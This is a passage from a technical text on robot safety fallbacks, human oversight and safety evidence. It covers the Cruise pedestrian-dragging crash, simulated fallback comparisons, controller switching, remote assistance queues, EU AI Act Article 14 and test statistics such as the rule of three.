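A fallback can also cause harm when the robot misjudges what has just happened. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released the investigation it had commissioned, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below count from when the taxi hit her.

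| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The taxi starts to brake |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| About 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | The traction control system reacts to her body resisting the car's motion |
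| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

The taxi had almost no lead time before the first impact. The pedestrian landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, and Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only by issuing the brake command by then. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, faults the taxi for speeding up while she was crossing in front of it a few seconds earlier. Slowing down then would have given it more time to react, and braking even slightly sooner would probably have reduced her injuries.

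The dragging had a different cause. The taxi had stopped, and the pedestrian would not have been dragged if it had stayed there. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software was no longer tracking the pedestrian's position accurately and classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over.

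The manoeuvre was pointless as well as dangerous, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end. The second error was in the map, which mislabelled the lane's edge and led the software to reject the location. One of the side cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. A much cruder check on the taxi's wheels, which didn't depend on locating her, finally stopped it.

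*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the pullover as an attempt to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", the industry's term for a state in which a vehicle can safely wait. Koopman suggests Cruise may have programmed the pullover in response to complaints about taxis blocking traffic, although the published investigation doesn't confirm this. The taxi sent a remote support centre a request for guidance but started moving without waiting for a reply.

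Suppose that dragging somebody is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The software should then have pulled over only if the probability that somebody was under the car was below one in 10,000. A collision detector that can mistake a frontal impact for a side impact is unlikely to be that reliable. Staying put would be wrong in some places, such as on a railway crossing, but on an ordinary city street the main harm is a traffic jam.

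Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its taxis had driven just over five million miles in total, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the problem before somebody got hurt. The company's software update would have kept the taxi stationary in the same situation.

### Four fallbacks beside a battery

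The Cruise crash is a single case, so it can't show how fallbacks compare under the same conditions. Cao and colleagues made that comparison in September 2026 with their simulated battery-sorting arm. They placed two terminals 50 millimetres apart on the arm's route, at the height where it carries a metal can. A run counted as hazardous if the can came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at once. Each condition had 192 runs, matched so that every fallback was tested from the same starting situations.

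The filter looked three control steps ahead and rejected any movement that broke its rule. The researchers tried three rules:

- **Both:** the can must not come within 20 millimetres of both terminals at once.
- **Either:** it must not come within 10 millimetres of either terminal.
- **Combined:** it must not come within 20 millimetres of both, or within 5 millimetres of either.

After a rejection, the arm used one of four fallbacks. *Holding* cancelled the movement of the can. *Retreat* moved the can away from the terminals in the direction that increased clearance most. *Sampled search* checked a fixed set of alternatives, starting with those closest to the policy's proposal, and took the first acceptable one. *Barrier projection* used a control barrier function to calculate a small correction to the proposed movement.

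| Fallback | Task success ("both" rule) | Hazard ("both" rule) | Hazard ("either" rule) | Hazard ("combined" rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 10.9% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 35.9% | 16.4% |

Retreating worked best overall, making the task much safer while barely lowering the success rate. Holding was about as safe, since 1.6% and 3.6% differ by only four runs in 192, but the arm completed far fewer tasks. With the "both" rule, the filter rejected 20.6% of the policy's actions under holding and only 2.0% under retreat. During a hold, the arm probably gets stuck because the scene stays the same and the policy keeps outputting the same movement. Backing away changes the policy's input, so it may approach differently.

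Holding didn't always reduce the hazard. In a second test, another policy carried a bowl past the battery and came too close in 9.4% of runs without a filter. With the "either" rule, holding left the rate at 9.4%, while retreating lowered it to 6.2%.

The choice of rule mattered much less than the choice of fallback. When Cao and colleagues tuned each rule's margin with retreat as the fallback, all three rules had hazard rates between 1.0% and 1.6% and success rates of about 43% or 44%.

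### Why small corrections left more hazard

Barrier projection and sampled search are both designed to preserve the policy's intended action, which keeps the can close to the terminals. Barrier projection allowed each movement to use up at most half of the remaining clearance beyond the margin. A can with 8 millimetres to spare could go to 4, then 2, then 1, getting closer to the forbidden area without entering it. When the researchers raised this limit to 90%, the hazard rate under the "combined" rule rose from 10.9% to 17.7%.

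However, changing how close to the edge sampled search aimed made little difference, so closeness to the edge may not be the whole explanation. The margins probably contributed too. The "either" rule allows the can to be 11 millimetres from each terminal, but the study counts anything within 20 millimetres of both as hazardous, so a correction can satisfy the rule and still produce a hazard.

A wider margin might narrow the gap between the fallbacks. In a separate test with new battery positions, Cao and colleagues used the "combined" rule with margins of 30 and 10 millimetres. The hazard rate was 11.5% without a filter, 2.6% with sampled search and 0.5% with retreat. Sampled search completed slightly more tasks than retreat, at 74.5% against 70.3%. Because the margins and battery positions both changed, the test doesn't isolate the effect of either.

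All these results assume the filter has the exact shapes and positions of the objects. Cao and colleagues therefore tested the "either" rule with retreat while giving the filter errors that stayed the same throughout each run. An error in the can's size, typically about 10 millimetres, raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 12.0%. Errors twice as large in the terminals' positions raised it only to 9.4%.

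Misjudging the can's size is worse than misjudging the terminals' positions because it affects both clearances in the same direction. If the can extends 10 millimetres further than the filter's estimate, a rule meant to keep it 10 millimetres from a terminal will let it touch. Errors in the two terminals' positions are independent, so the filter may be too strict at one terminal and too lenient at the other. In a home, the same problem could arise if a robot allowed for the body of a mug but not its handle.

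The study used no charged batteries, and a can that comes within 20 millimetres of two terminals doesn't necessarily short them. The arm also had free space to retreat into. An arm with a wall or a person behind it would need another option.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Retreat works for an arm moving slowly over a bench, but a fast robot may need a backup controller. The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, provides one. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the robot, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A decision module monitors the robot's state and switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover it.

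The difficult part is knowing how late the switch can be. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, calculate this for a chosen recovery mode. Before deployment, they work out a region around the recovery mode's planned path, called a *tube*, from which the recovery mode is certain to bring the robot back safely, provided the mathematical assumptions hold. If the switch happens inside the tube, then

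d(t) ≤ d₀ × e^(−γt)

where *d₀* is the robot's distance from the planned path at the switch, *d(t)* is its distance *t* seconds later, and γ is the rate of recovery. The distance can combine position with speed and other quantities. At γ = 0.14 per second, the value in one of the paper's simulations, it halves at least every five seconds.

If the tube has radius *r*, the robot stays inside as long as disturbances such as wind push it outwards at a rate of no more than γr. The edge of the tube is therefore a cautious estimate of the point of no return for that fallback, and a different fallback would have a different tube.

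While the robot works, the monitor does the following:

1. It lets the ordinary policy run without changing its actions.
2. It predicts the policy's path a few seconds ahead and finds when that path would leave the tube.
3. It chooses a moment before then to switch, preferring one at which recovery would help most and the change of control would be least abrupt.
4. It hands control to the recovery mode, which stays in charge from then on.

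Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone flying past an obstacle of uncertain size. The fast plan was based on a radius of 0.30 metres, but the obstacle was always more than twice that size. The drone switched to a wider path in time and reached its goal in all 20 trials. A filter that blended fast and cautious commands also succeeded every time, but its flights took 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 5.2 for switching. Switching brought the drone closer to the obstacle, with a minimum clearance of 0.15 metres compared with 0.23 for the filter.

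A third method, an ordinary barrier filter, crashed in all 20 trials. The researchers gave it the same mistaken radius as the fast plan and no cautious alternative, so the result is weak evidence about barrier filters in general.

They also ran the monitor on a full-sized autonomous racing car, at up to 20 metres per second in the rain. The ordinary mode followed an aggressive line around the track, and the recovery mode followed a gentler one. During a 30-minute run, the monitor switched eight times, and the car settled onto the gentler line each time. In one case, the monitor predicted that switching after 1.68 seconds would be too late, and it switched at 0.75 seconds. That left 0.93 seconds before the predicted limit, and changing modes took about half a second.

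These eight recoveries are good evidence that the method can work on a real machine in bad conditions. But the monitor switched every time, so it is unknown how many of the eight corners would otherwise have ended in a crash. The onboard computer also used approximations to keep up with the car, so the guarantee depends on the errors staying within the assumed limits.

The one-way switch would be a practical problem for a household robot. If most alarms are false, the robot would soon spend most of its time in recovery mode. It would need a tested rule for returning to its normal tasks, which Berrueta and colleagues leave to future work. The guarantee also covers only what the mathematical model includes, so a recovery mode that keeps a humanoid upright could still let it spill the tea it is carrying.

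### Switching to a stronger policy

Many manipulation tasks have no verified controller to switch to. In June 2026, *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested the alternative of switching to a larger learned policy when a smaller one seems about to fail. The system shares its name with the barrier filter in the SafeDojo comparison but works quite differently.

The small policy, SmolVLA, has 450 million parameters, and the larger one, a version of π0.5, has about 4.1 billion. A classifier estimates the risk of failure from the small policy's internal activations. If the risk crosses a threshold, the larger policy takes over when the current chunk of ten actions ends and keeps control for at least three chunks. Control returns to the small policy once the risk has stayed low for a while.

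On its own, the small policy failed in 646 of 700 simulated runs. Chen compared AEGIS with two controls that used the larger policy about as much but did not use the classifier to decide when.

| Method | Failures recovered, out of 646 | Successes disrupted, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 65 | 10 |
| Switching at times unrelated to the warning | 30 | 17 |
| Switching at random | 33 | 10 |

The classifier's timing roughly doubled the number of recoveries, so the warning contained useful information. But AEGIS recovered only 10% of the failures, while backing up and trying again with the same small policy recovered 15.5%, and using the larger policy from the start recovered 31.9%. AEGIS saves computation by using the larger policy for only 38% of the steps. If the robot could injure somebody, running the larger policy all the time is probably worth the extra computation.

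AEGIS recovered 10.1% of failures but spoiled 18.5% of successes, and it came out ahead only because the small policy nearly always failed. At these rates, it helps only if the original policy fails more than about 65% of the time. With a policy that succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, it would rescue about five of the 50 failures and spoil about 176 of the successes. A better policy would probably trigger fewer alarms, but a team would have to measure this before switching the system on.

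A stronger policy completes more tasks, but nobody has shown that it can avoid a given injury from the state where it takes over, so it is also not a trusted controller in the Simplex sense. Chen counted completed tasks and did not measure physical damage.

### Choosing and testing a fallback for each hazard

No single fallback suits every row of a hazard list, so a team has to choose one for each, as follows.

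1. **Describe the robot at the moment of the alarm.** Note how fast it is moving, what it is holding, who is nearby and whether it needs power to stay upright.
2. **List the available fallbacks and where each one ends.** The options include stopping, backing away, putting the load down, switching to another controller and handing over to a person. For each end state, note how long it stays safe. A drone can hover only until its battery runs down.
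3. **Rule out any fallback that relies on the part that has failed.** If the camera is faulty, the robot shouldn't have to find a new table with it. Digit's early falls came from depending on a communication link that could fail.
4. **Consider what happens if the diagnosis is wrong.** If the robot can't reliably tell two situations apart, it should prefer the fallback whose worst result somebody can repair. After the Cruise collision, that meant staying still.
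5. **Measure how long the fallback takes at its slowest.** If putting a mug down takes four seconds, an alarm 1.2 seconds before the point of no return is too late for it, and the team needs an earlier alarm or a quicker fallback.
6. **Add a last resort.** The barrier projection found no acceptable correction in 9% of Cao and colleagues' interventions, and the arm then had to hold still.

For the robot carrying hot tea, the result might look like this.

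| Alarm | First choice | Last resort |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is about to cross the robot's path | Slow down gently and turn away, keeping the mug level | Stop as gently as the distance allows |
| The mug is slipping | Tighten the grip, then put the mug on the nearest clear surface | Lower the mug towards the floor, away from people |
| The camera fails | Put the mug on a surface within reach that the robot had already identified | Stand still, hold the mug level and call for help |
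| The robot is losing its balance | Take a recovery step with the mug held away from people | Fall away from people |

The team should then test each fallback with cold water and a dummy, triggering it at random points in ordinary deliveries as well as in staged failures, because most alarms in real use will be false. Some tests should include a broken communication link, a wrong estimate of the load's size or a person standing where the robot would retreat. The team should start each fallback from the same situations and compare it with letting the robot carry on, to see whether the fallback reduces harm or only stops the robot from finishing.

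The fallback also has to be reliable. At the medium threshold in the delivery example, the monitor catches four of the five burns in time and raises about 50 false alarms, so the robot uses its fallback about 54 times. If one use in 20 spills tea on somebody, the fallback causes nearly three burns, compared with the four it is meant to prevent. It does more good than harm only if it fails less than about 7% of the time. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 39 trials in a row without a spill, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299.

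## Bringing in a human in time

Some of the tea robot's fallbacks end with a call for help. The call can prevent an injury only if somebody responds before the point of no return, and what that person can do depends on their role.

| Person | What they do | A failure they can prevent | A failure they cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody on site with a stop control | Halts the robot | An arm slowly pressing somebody against a table | A mug that is already falling |
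| Remote adviser | Answers a question while the robot waits | Pouring ammonia into a bucket of bleach | A collision within the next second |
| Remote operator | Takes over the robot's motion | Dropping a needle that the gripper holds badly but still holds | A humanoid's fall |
| Supervisor | Authorises a hazardous step beforehand | Cutting a building's power outside scheduled maintenance | A slip while the robot carries out the approved step |

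One team can combine several of these roles. *HELP* (2026) describes a system for training robots with human corrections, in which two people usually supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots on site and can use a portable keyboard to call for a takeover of any of them. The other person then steers that robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset. Learning to do this well can take weeks or months. To insert a test tube, for example, the operator has to slow down and lift the arm to leave enough clearance above the hole.

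The type of stop control also affects how quickly a person can intervene. *HATS* (2026) lets one person run several robot arms and interrupt them by voice. In collision tests, the spoken command worked 90% of the time, and the only failure came from a transcription error. Without supervision, every test failed. But the software takes 1.5 seconds to recognise a command, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 75 centimetres in that time. The system keeps a physical emergency stop as a last resort.

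### Where the time goes

For a remote operator, the takeover time is

T_human = t_alert + t_link + t_understand + t_act

where the terms are the time to notice the alert, the connection delay in both directions, the time to understand the scene, and the time to take the controls and give a command. The robot then needs time to carry out the command.

The connection is usually the quickest part of bringing in a human. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US driverless-vehicle companies, lists average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds for most companies that answered. The worst case any of them disclosed was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. An adviser confirming that a road is closed can tolerate a delay that would make steering very difficult,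 but no study has established a similar limit for giving advice.

People take much longer to respond than the connection does. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of people in partly automated cars. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds across studies. The measurement ends when manual driving starts, so these figures exclude the time needed to steer or brake out of danger.

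Average response times also don't show how slow the slowest responses are. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. Remote operators can also be slow because they are doing something else. In Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), a reading task slowed remote drivers by an average of 5.3 seconds.

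Suppose the tea robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second when its camera detects what might be a sleeping dog four metres ahead. The robot should stay at least one metre away. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, a 2026 study of automated cars, calculates the time available as the distance to the hazard minus the safety distance, divided by the speed. For the robot, this is (4 − 1)/0.5 = 6 seconds.

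| Step | Attentive operator | Operator who was reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and video reach the operator | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Operator notices, understands the scene and takes the controls | 2.72 s | 8.02 s |
| Command reaches the robot | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Robot brakes gently | 0.50 s | 0.50 s |
| Total | 3.52 s | 8.82 s |

The attentive operator has about 2.5 seconds to spare, while the one who was reading is nearly three seconds too late. The example is optimistic because it uses an average measured in people who were already sitting in the car and could look around. If the alarm came only 1.2 seconds before the point of no return, as in the simulated tests of ReAP, neither operator could help.

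Real cars have given even less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two production cars in situations their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One warned the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. An average driver would need about five times as much warning.

In the car study that provides the formula, if the time available is shorter than the takeover time, the car strengthens its warning and brakes or steadies itself without waiting for the driver. A household robot should likewise slow down or stop as soon as it detects the possible dog, then ask for help from a position where it can wait.

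### Deciding when to ask

A robot can ask for help because a runtime monitor has raised an alarm or because its instruction is ambiguous. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual starting point for calibrated requests. It works with a language model that plans the robot's next step.

1. The model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and lists several possible next steps, including "none of these".
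2. It gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The team sets the threshold by conformal calibration on scenarios where it knows the right answer. With 19 scenarios and a 5% error target, the threshold is the lowest probability the model gave to a right answer. In a new scenario of the same kind, the right option has at least a 95% chance of staying on the list.

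Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and somebody says "put the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one to use, which might prevent a fire. If the model gives the metal bowl 0.85 and the plastic one 0.10, the robot puts the metal bowl in without asking.

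The 5% target permits some mistakes like this, so a team can add a stricter rule for irreversible steps, such as having the robot ask a human whenever an option on the team's hazard list has a probability above 1%. The robot will ask more questions, but the original guarantee still holds because the rule only adds options to the robot's list.

Later methods mostly try to reduce unnecessary questions. LAP, by James Mullen and Dinesh Manocha (2024), also scores whether each action is possible and safe in the scene. In their real-world tests, it needed over 33% less human help than earlier methods at a success rate of 70%. Introspective planning, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2024), gives the model explanations from similar past cases before it rates the options, which also reduces unnecessary questions.

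All these methods deal with uncertainty about what to do next. They would not detect a mug slipping out of the robot's hand, and they assume the person gives the right answer.

### One supervisor and twenty robots

Suppose 20 robots each make three requests an hour, and each request takes one minute to handle. That is 20 × 3 × 1 = 60 minutes of work every hour, so one supervisor has no free time. Some requests will overlap, so some will have to wait, including urgent ones.

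Queues form well before the hour is full. If requests arrive at random and each takes a time *s*, the average wait is

W = ρs / [2(1 − ρ)]

where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that requests fill.

| Robots | Share of the hour filled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | No limit |

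In practice, the queue for 20 robots would grow until so many robots were waiting that fewer new requests came in. Moving urgent requests to the front helps only partly. With ten robots, the supervisor is busy half the time, and an urgent request that arrives during that time still waits 30 seconds on average for the current one to finish. The supervisor could interrupt the current request, but that would leave another robot waiting partway through.

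*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies a similar calculation to measured data. A person helped one robot arm with four tasks while it was learning. Inserting a test tube needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation, so ten such robots would take up 10 × 42/1,365, or 30.8%, of one person's time. The lowest figure for the four tasks was 8.5%. These are estimates from a single robot and, according to the paper, such averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

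Companies may plan for much higher ratios. According to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, some commercial models assign more than 30 vehicles to one operator. Whether one operator can handle that many depends on how often the vehicles request help, which all seven companies in the Markey investigation refused to disclose. False alarms also take up the operator's time.

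### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has disclosed more than most companies about its remote staff. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although not every vehicle is on the road at once.

The agents advise a car only when it sends a request, and they do not watch the cars continuously. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject their suggestions. Waymo explained in a letter to Senator Markey that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. A specialised team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. That team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at two miles per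 hour, but as of February it had used this tool only in training.

The letter gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's review. The median one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds from the US centres and 250 from those abroad. Waymo has not published the slowest response times, which matter most if a car is waiting somewhere dangerous.

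Waymo also states that the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. When one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, the car's software applied the brakes. The remote agent called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The child reported minor injuries.

Requests for human help can quickly form a queue, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the spike in requests created a backlog.

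According to the company's later filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

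SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least three stationary Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes. A car that waits at a junction may keep its passenger safe but endanger a patient by delaying an ambulance.

The queueing formula would not have predicted the backlog, because it assumes that requests are independent, whereas the power cut caused many cars to send the same request at once. A team should therefore work out what happens if every robot requests help in the same minute. Waymo has since added a way to mark a blackout area, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests.

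Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, describes a requirement any team could adopt. The truck's safety should not depend on a remote specialist answering. If none answers, for whatever reason, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, human oversight is a legal requirement for some robots. Article 14 of the AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

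- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For a walking robot, a button that only cuts the power would probably not meet the last requirement.

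The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 sets no maximum for response time or robots per supervisor, so a team has to justify its own figures.

The design duty falls on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A family using a robot privately at home does not have this duty, so the provider cannot assume that a trained overseer will be present.

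Under the text adopted in 2024, a robot's AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, including those on machinery. An AI system that is itself such a product is also high-risk. Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars, which have separate vehicle legislation.

The original start dates were 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products and 2 August 2026 for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than August 2028 and December 2027, respectively. A team should check the current consolidated text for both the dates and the treatment of machinery.

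### Approving an irreversible step

If a robot can wait safely, a person can approve its action beforehand instead of having to intervene in time to stop it. A person who knows about a hazard that the sensors cannot detect, such as a guest's allergy, is often the best available safeguard against it.

But the person can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, records no crash. The agency has not yet determined the cause, so this may not be a case of automation bias. But the car was in a safe position until it received the answer, and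 its ability to reject bad advice did not stop it from passing the bus.

How much a person's approval adds depends on how the robot combines it with its own software check. Suppose a robot proposes 100 dangerous steps, of which the software catches 90, and a person judging independently would catch 80%.

| Arrangement | Dangerous steps that go ahead |
|---|---|
| Software check alone | 10 |
| Both must approve, and the person judges independently | 2 |
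| Both must approve, but the person copies the software's verdict half the time | 6 |
| The person's verdict replaces the software's | 20 |

When the software and a person must both approve a step, automation bias triples the number of dangerous steps that go ahead, but the result is still better than with the software alone. The worst arrangement lets the person overrule a correct refusal by the software. An irreversible step should therefore require the person's approval as well as the software's. If an exception is unavoidable, as with the force limit during chest compressions, the person should confirm the specific facts that justify it.

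The way the robot asks can also reduce the bias. A person has to look to answer "Is there anything in this bucket?" but can say yes to "Bucket empty, continue?" without checking. The robot should show the evidence before the software's verdict, and treat silence as a refusal if it can safely wait. It should also ask rarely enough that the person reads each request properly. If it asks before lifting every cup, the person will probably approve out of habit when it asks to pick up bleach.

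An approval can also go out of date. For instance, somebody might allow the robot to pour boiling water while the toddler is asleep, and the toddler might then wake up. The approval should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of them changes. The robot must then wait for new authorisation, as the arm did in the electrical-switching study.

If waiting for an answer would be dangerous, the robot should use a fallback that the team has already approved and tested, then ask for help.

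## Gathering evidence that the robot is safe enough to release

Once a team has chosen a robot's safeguards, the decision whether to release it should rest on a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the tea robot, the claim might be that it will burn somebody in fewer than one in 100,000 deliveries, in one flat, with a lid on the mug. For every irreversible failure on the hazard list, the argument would then describe the safeguard, its tests and the assumptions behind those tests.

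A success rate provides very little evidence that a robot is safe enough to release, because it measures how often the robot completes a delivery rather than how often it burns someone. The tests used to calculate it also rarely include a dead camera or a visiting child. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando describes a hospital robot that can navigate a corridor but fails in use because of lift access, staff routines and patient privacy.

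Ando also objects to averaging safety with other qualities. Suppose a robot scores 0.99 for competence and 0.41 for safety on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.70, which looks respectable. Ando would instead require a minimum safety score, and a robot below it would not be ready, however competent it is. Each industry would have to set its own minimum.

### The rule of three

Suppose the tea robot completes *n* test deliveries without burning anyone. If the true chance of a burn is *p* per delivery, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest burn rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

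(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. The last column shows how long the tests would take one robot at ten deliveries a day.

| Clean deliveries | Burn rate could still be as high as | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
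| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 82 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 822 years |

A single burn raises the number of deliveries needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 100 to about 470, and a second raises it to about 630. The team can't fix the fault, delete the failure and carry on counting, because the deliveries before the fix tested a different robot.

### Trials that repeat each other

The rule assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Robot tests often break this assumption. If a team runs 30 deliveries in each of ten rooms, a slippery floor in one room affects all 30 deliveries there. A common correction is

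effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of trials per room and ρ is the correlation between results in the same room. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 deliveries are worth about 77, and the burn rate could be as high as 3.9%. If the room settles the result completely, they are worth only ten, and the limit is 26%. A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the safest course is to use many rooms and few repeats.

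Testing more robots doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence. A thousand robots running the same policy share its weaknesses, and a power cut or a bad update can affect all of them at once. Testers can also hide failures by catching a mug whenever it wobbles. Even independent trials provide no evidence about conditions they left out, so 300 deliveries to adults can't support a claim about toddlers.

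### How well simulation predicts real failures

Since no team can wait 822 years, most of the trials have to be simulated. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026) tested how closely a world model's predictions match real results. The researchers ran each of six policies in the same 90 real sessions, for 540 runs in all. For every run, the world model received the first camera image and the policy's actions and generated a video of what would follow. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

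The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. The correlation for failure rates is the same, since each failure rate is 1 minus the success rate. With only six policies, the true correlation could be from about 0.85 to above 0.99, but even 0.85 would make the world model useful for choosing between policies.

Showing that one policy is safe requires an accurate estimate of its failure rate, which a high correlation between simulated and real results doesn't guarantee. If three policies fail in 2%, 4% and 6% of real runs and a simulator predicts 1%, 2% and 3%, the correlation is perfect even though the simulator predicts only half the failures. Errors in predicted success and failure rates are common. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than on real robots. The survey *When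 the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a world model whose predictions correlated fairly well with the real performance of Google's robot policies (0.86) but underestimated their success.

*DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one reason world models can overestimate a robot's success rate. When a gripper fails to grasp an object, some models generate a video in which it succeeds. Extra training reduced the average error in predicted success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of seven points hardly matters when a team is comparing a 40% success rate with an 80% one, but it is far too large when the team needs to show that a robot fails in fewer than 1% of runs.

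A world model can also predict the right number of failures but the wrong kind. If it predicts missed grasps in place of hot spills, the total is correct but the predictions omit the risk of burns. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares the types of failure and the stage of the task at which they occur, in two simulators and on a Unitree G1 humanoid. A team could make the same comparison for the failures on its own hazard list.

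Teams can correct a failure rate estimated in simulation by running paired trials, which test the same situation in simulation and in reality. Suppose a policy fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, the simulated robot fails five times and the real one seven, so the team adds two percentage points and estimates a real failure rate of 6%. The survey describes the SureSim method, which combines simulated and real trials and calculates the uncertainty of the estimate. When simulated results predicted the paired real ones poorly, adding more simulation made the estimate no more precise than the real trials alone. Burns are harder to estimate because 100 real trials will probably include none, so the team will have nothing to correct the simulation with.

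Simulation takes few enough resources to cover many more situations, though. *RoboWorld* (2026) had eight policies react to a world model's predicted images as they would to a real camera. It reproduced a real-world benchmark in the equivalent of 100 hours on a single high-end processor, and its results agreed more closely with the real ones as the number and variety of trials grew.

### Causing faults on purpose

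Some dangerous conditions are rare in ordinary use but easy to create. In *fault injection*, testers cover a camera, cut the network connection or give the robot a wrong estimate of its load. Ando's list of conditions to test also includes sensor drift, a low battery, blocked routes and a shortage of staff.

Fault injection saves trials because it separates two questions:

P(burn through this fault) = P(fault) × P(burn, given the fault)

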